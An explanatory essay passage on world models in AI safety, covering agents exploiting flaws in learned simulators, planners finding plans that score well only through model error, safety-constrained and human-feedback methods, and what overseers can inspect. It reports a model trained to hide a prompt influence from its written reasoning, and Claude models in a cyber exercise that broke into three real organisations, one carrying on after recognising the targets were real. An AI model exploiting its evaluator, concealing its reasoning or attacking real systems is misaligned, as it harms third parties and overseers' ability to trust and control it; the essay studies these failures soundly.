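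The same calculation works for a planner, but only while its model, its goal and the length of its search stay as they were in the trials. People like planners because these settings are easy to change, but any change can lead to actions nobody has seen before. Even with the same settings, a planner that finds a tree across the road might work out a route over a playing field. A fixed policy can also fail in a new situation, but it is less likely to produce an entirely new strategy, unless it has learned to plan internally like the Sokoban agent.

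### An agent that cheated its own simulation

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a version of the video game Doom. (Their paper, *World Models*, has the same title as the 2026 survey of the field.) In the game, monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a small controller entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that sometimes stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all, and that could make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had moved into situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model's predictions were wrong. The controller also received the model's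 internal state as an input, which made such flaws easier to find.

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation less predictable. The world model assigns probabilities to possible next outcomes, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
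|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller got an almost perfect score in training without learning to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At higher temperatures, the simulation became too hard to learn from.

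Ha and Schmidhuber would have picked the worst controller if they had relied on the simulated scores alone. They had to test in the real game to find the right temperature. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

### Why a planner finds the same flaws

A planner that never trains on its simulations can be misled in the same way, because it also looks for whatever scores best in the model. Suppose the robot's model is wrong about one route in 100 and predicts that this route takes no time. If the robot simulates 10 routes at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance of including a misjudged one. If it simulates 300, the chance is 95 per cent, and it will choose a misjudged route whenever it finds one. A longer search finds more good plans, but it also finds more plans that score well only because the model is wrong.

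Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models. In one task, an agent had to get through a door into another room. The planner tried 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, generated 300 more like them, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The researchers carried out the best plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, although the predicted results kept improving. After 60 rounds it was 28 per cent.

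By the thirtieth round, the planner no longer solved 52 per cent of the problems it had solved at some point. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this share was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven and at most 8 per cent in the other six. An engineer who tested a planner with a short search could therefore be wrong to assume that a longer search would be at least as safe.

Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. It reduced the loss in the door task from 52 to 37 per cent. In a task where a robot arm moved a cube, the loss stayed at 16 per cent because the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

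Tian and colleagues' own remedy compares a plan's actions with its predicted results. They trained a small network on recorded data to estimate the movement between two successive states. If a plan's actions add up to a step left but its predicted states look like a step right, the planner lowers the plan's score. The network estimates only the total of each block of five actions, because many different sequences of five actions lead to the same place. This check raised success in the door task from 39 to 76 per cent and added at most about 3 per cent to the planning time in the cases they measured.

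Another remedy is to train the world model on the planner's mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) takes the action sequences that a planner proposes, runs them in an accurate simulator to see where they lead, and retrains the model on the results. This works only where such a simulator exists or where trying out bad plans is harmless. Retraining also gives up part of the planner's advantage, because engineers tested the model as it was before the change.

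Can designers avoid the problem by making the model nearly perfect? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that a small error can be enough. It calls a model *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) in the real world, but J′(π′) > J′(π) in the model,

where J and J′ are the expected total rewards. Say the road is really worth 6 and the bridge 5. A model that puts them at 9 and 8 is wrong about both but ranks them correctly. A model that puts them at 6 and 6.1 is closer to the truth, but sends the robot over the bridge.

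A model may well rank two policies correctly. But an agent can usually vary its behaviour by tiny amounts, for example by taking the bridge 31 per cent of the time instead of 30. The paper proves that if the available policies include some policy and all small variations on it, a model can avoid exploitation only if its predicted rewards rank every policy in the same order as the real rewards, or in the trivial case where either the predicted or the real rewards are equal for all policies. Otherwise, some small change in behaviour raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one.

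The proof shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that an agent will find the pair or that choosing the worse policy would do much damage. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", within which a looser version of the standard holds. That gives designers another reason to limit how far ahead an agent plans, besides Holtman's argument that a short-sighted agent has no long-term schemes.

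The theorem applies to both training and planning, but a planner that replans after each action can abandon a bad plan if the first step did no lasting harm. Such a planner still fails in some cases. In the cube task, Tian and colleagues' planner succeeded 70 per cent of the time with replanning alone and 81 per cent when they added their check.

### Making the mistakes where they do no harm

The best case for training in imagination is that an agent learning by trial and error can make its errors in a simulator instead of in the actual task. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), several agents learned to drive entirely inside a learned simulator, and never left the road in the actual task during training. An agent that trained in the task itself spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance.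 The comparison is a little unfair to that agent because its reward did not specifically penalize driving on the grass. It also covers only the agents' own training, and leaves out any time spent off the road while collecting data for the simulator.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built a system that can either plan with a learned model or train in it. Besides a reward, it predicts a *cost*, which counts events such as hitting an obstacle. It tries to maximise

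reward − λ × (cost − limit),

and raises λ when costs are too high. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, and another has a reward of 8 and no cost. With λ at 0.5, the risky plan wins by 8.5 to 8 (leaving out the limit, which affects both equally). With λ at 1, the safe plan wins by 8 to 7.

The planning version simulates hundreds of action sequences 15 steps ahead. If enough stay within the cost limit, it chooses from those. Otherwise, it looks for the sequences with the lowest cost. The training version uses imagined sequences of the same length to improve a policy in advance. On two racing tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the trained version with DreamerV3, an earlier agent that trains in imagination but pursues only reward.

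| Task | Cost, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer | Reward, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing (cost 1 for each step with a skidding wheel) | 580.1 | 0.04 | 775.1 | 763.1 |
| Formula One track with barriers | 56.36 | 0.43 | 32.2 | 25.3 |

Nothing in DreamerV3's training discouraged skidding, so it was bound to have higher costs. A better comparison for SafeDreamer is LAMBDA, which also learns from a world model under a cost limit. Over five robot tasks, SafeDreamer's costs were 94.3 per cent lower than LAMBDA's, for similar rewards.

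Neither version of SafeDreamer was better on every task. Where obstacles moved around, the planning version got more reward, perhaps because it could predict their movements as it went. In a box-pushing task, the best method was for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box. The version trained in imagination found this method, but the planners struggled to find it in the limited number of short action sequences they could try.

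The model also made small prediction errors. It predicted a tiny cost even in completely safe places, so a planner with a cost limit of zero might have rejected every plan. Huang and colleagues therefore set the limit at 2. The trained version could work with a limit of zero on some tasks, though it needed more data.

SafeDreamer can also make unsafe mistakes in the task itself while it trains, because it starts by acting at random there and keeps acting there throughout. The figures in the table cover only its performance after training.

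SafeDreamer's caution can also stop it from learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which presents a rival system, confirmed that SafeDreamer had very few violations but found that it earned much less reward. It learned nothing on some four-legged robot tasks that methods without a world model did learn. An agent that barely moves will rarely hit anything, so violation counts mean little without the rewards.

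More recent work applies the idea to larger systems. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video model for the safety training of robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. But most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks. *Second Thoughts* (2026) reports gains from planning in a world model, but warns that its benchmark results do not establish real-world safety and names errors in the model and in planning as important limitations.

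### Asking people about things that have not happened

Counting collisions works only if designers can define harm in advance. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method for cases where they can't. Before an agent acts, the system generates examples of what the agent might do, and a person judges them.

The system first learns a world model from existing data, such as recordings of random movement. It then uses the model to generate short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels, and the system converts the predictions into a reward. For example, if good steps are worth 1, neutral ones 0 and unsafe ones −10, a step with a predicted 60 per cent chance of being good and 10 per cent chance of being unsafe scores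 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Finally, the agent plans with the world model and the learned reward.

ReQueST shows the person four kinds of behaviour: behaviour that the networks disagree about, behaviour they rate very highly, behaviour they rate very poorly, and behaviour unlike any it has shown before. The highly rated examples matter most for the problem Ha and Schmidhuber found. If the networks have wrongly learned to reward something useless or dangerous, the person can see the mistake and correct it before the agent acts on it.

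In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal in the lower left corner without entering a trap in the upper right. Agents started near the goal during training, so those that learned only from their own movements rarely encountered the trap. In the final test, agents started in the upper right corner. Those that had learned only from their own movements failed 75 per cent of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap, because the system had already collected feedback on imaginary positions inside it.

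Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that imagined positions would help, and they used a program instead of human judges. They also point out that collecting data for the world model may take an agent into unsafe places, though one model can then be used for many tasks.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, dealt with both limitations by hiring people to give the judgements and training the simulator on recordings of people moving safely through a three-dimensional game. The resulting agent still behaved unsafely, but only about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

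ReQueST learns from a person's real opinions of imagined behaviour, and does not treat the imagined outcomes as evidence about the world. The person's opinions add information, much as a proof checker adds information to proofs that a model has invented. The method also combines training and planning. It uses imagined behaviour to train its estimate of what people want, then plans its actions afresh for each task.

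### What an overseer can inspect

For each decision, a planner can record the options it simulated, the results it predicted and the scores it gave them. An overseer can read this record before the robot moves and stop it from driving over the playing field. A trained policy normally supplies only the action. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had only 1,088 parameters, but nobody reading them would have guessed that the controller made simulated fireballs disappear.

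Engineers could save all the imagined experience that a policy trained on, but this might run to millions of steps, and the record wouldn't show which steps led to a particular action. ReQueST leaves a more useful record, because the examples it shows people reveal what its reward networks have learned. A person can keep correcting the networks until the behaviour to which they assign high reward is actually good.

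A planner's record shows what its model predicted, which may be wrong. Tian and colleagues tested whether the predictions could be used to tell plans that failed from plans that worked. They measured how often a score correctly ranked a random pair of plans, one failed and one successful, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's predicted cost scored 0.51 in the door task and 0.55 in the cube task. The best of several tests for unfamiliar situations scored only 0.56 and 0.63.

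For nearly all the failed plans, the model predicted a final state about as close to the training data as a real one would be. An overseer shown a picture of that predicted state would probably have seen the agent at its goal and approved the plan. To catch the mistake, she would need something besides the prediction, such as an accurate simulator.

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is easier to read than a table of simulated routes. However, it may leave out what influenced the answer. For instance, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to act on a fact from its prompt without mentioning the prompt in its reasoning. An overseer has more reason to trust a record if training has not rewarded the system for how the record looks.

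### Taking the real world for a simulation

People and machines can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as imaginary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which this caused harm. Anthropic had been testing how well its Claude models could break into computer systems in fictional exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment, the models could reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

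According to Anthropic, the models treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised this but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another noted that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

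Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were following instructions in what they believed was a simulation. That explanation fits the parts of the runs in which a model believed its targets were simulated, but it is less convincing for the oldest model, which carried on after recognising that they were real. Anthropic is also judging its own products. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

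Investigators could work out from the models' written reasoning what each one had taken to be real, but that reasoning did not prevent the harm. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It found all three incidents within two days, among 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

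An AI system that is told "this is a simulation" should be able to revise that belief if the evidence contradicts it. How sure it needs to be that the simulation is real depends on what it is about to do. Suppose completing an exercise is worth 1 unit, which the system loses if it stops unnecessarily, and breaking into a real company's system does 1,000 units of harm. The system should then go ahead only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the target is simulated.

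Testers may not want a model that stops at every realistic detail, since testing it would reveal little about what it could do. They would do better to seal the simulation, so that safety does not depend on what the model concludes about it. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in, and that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.
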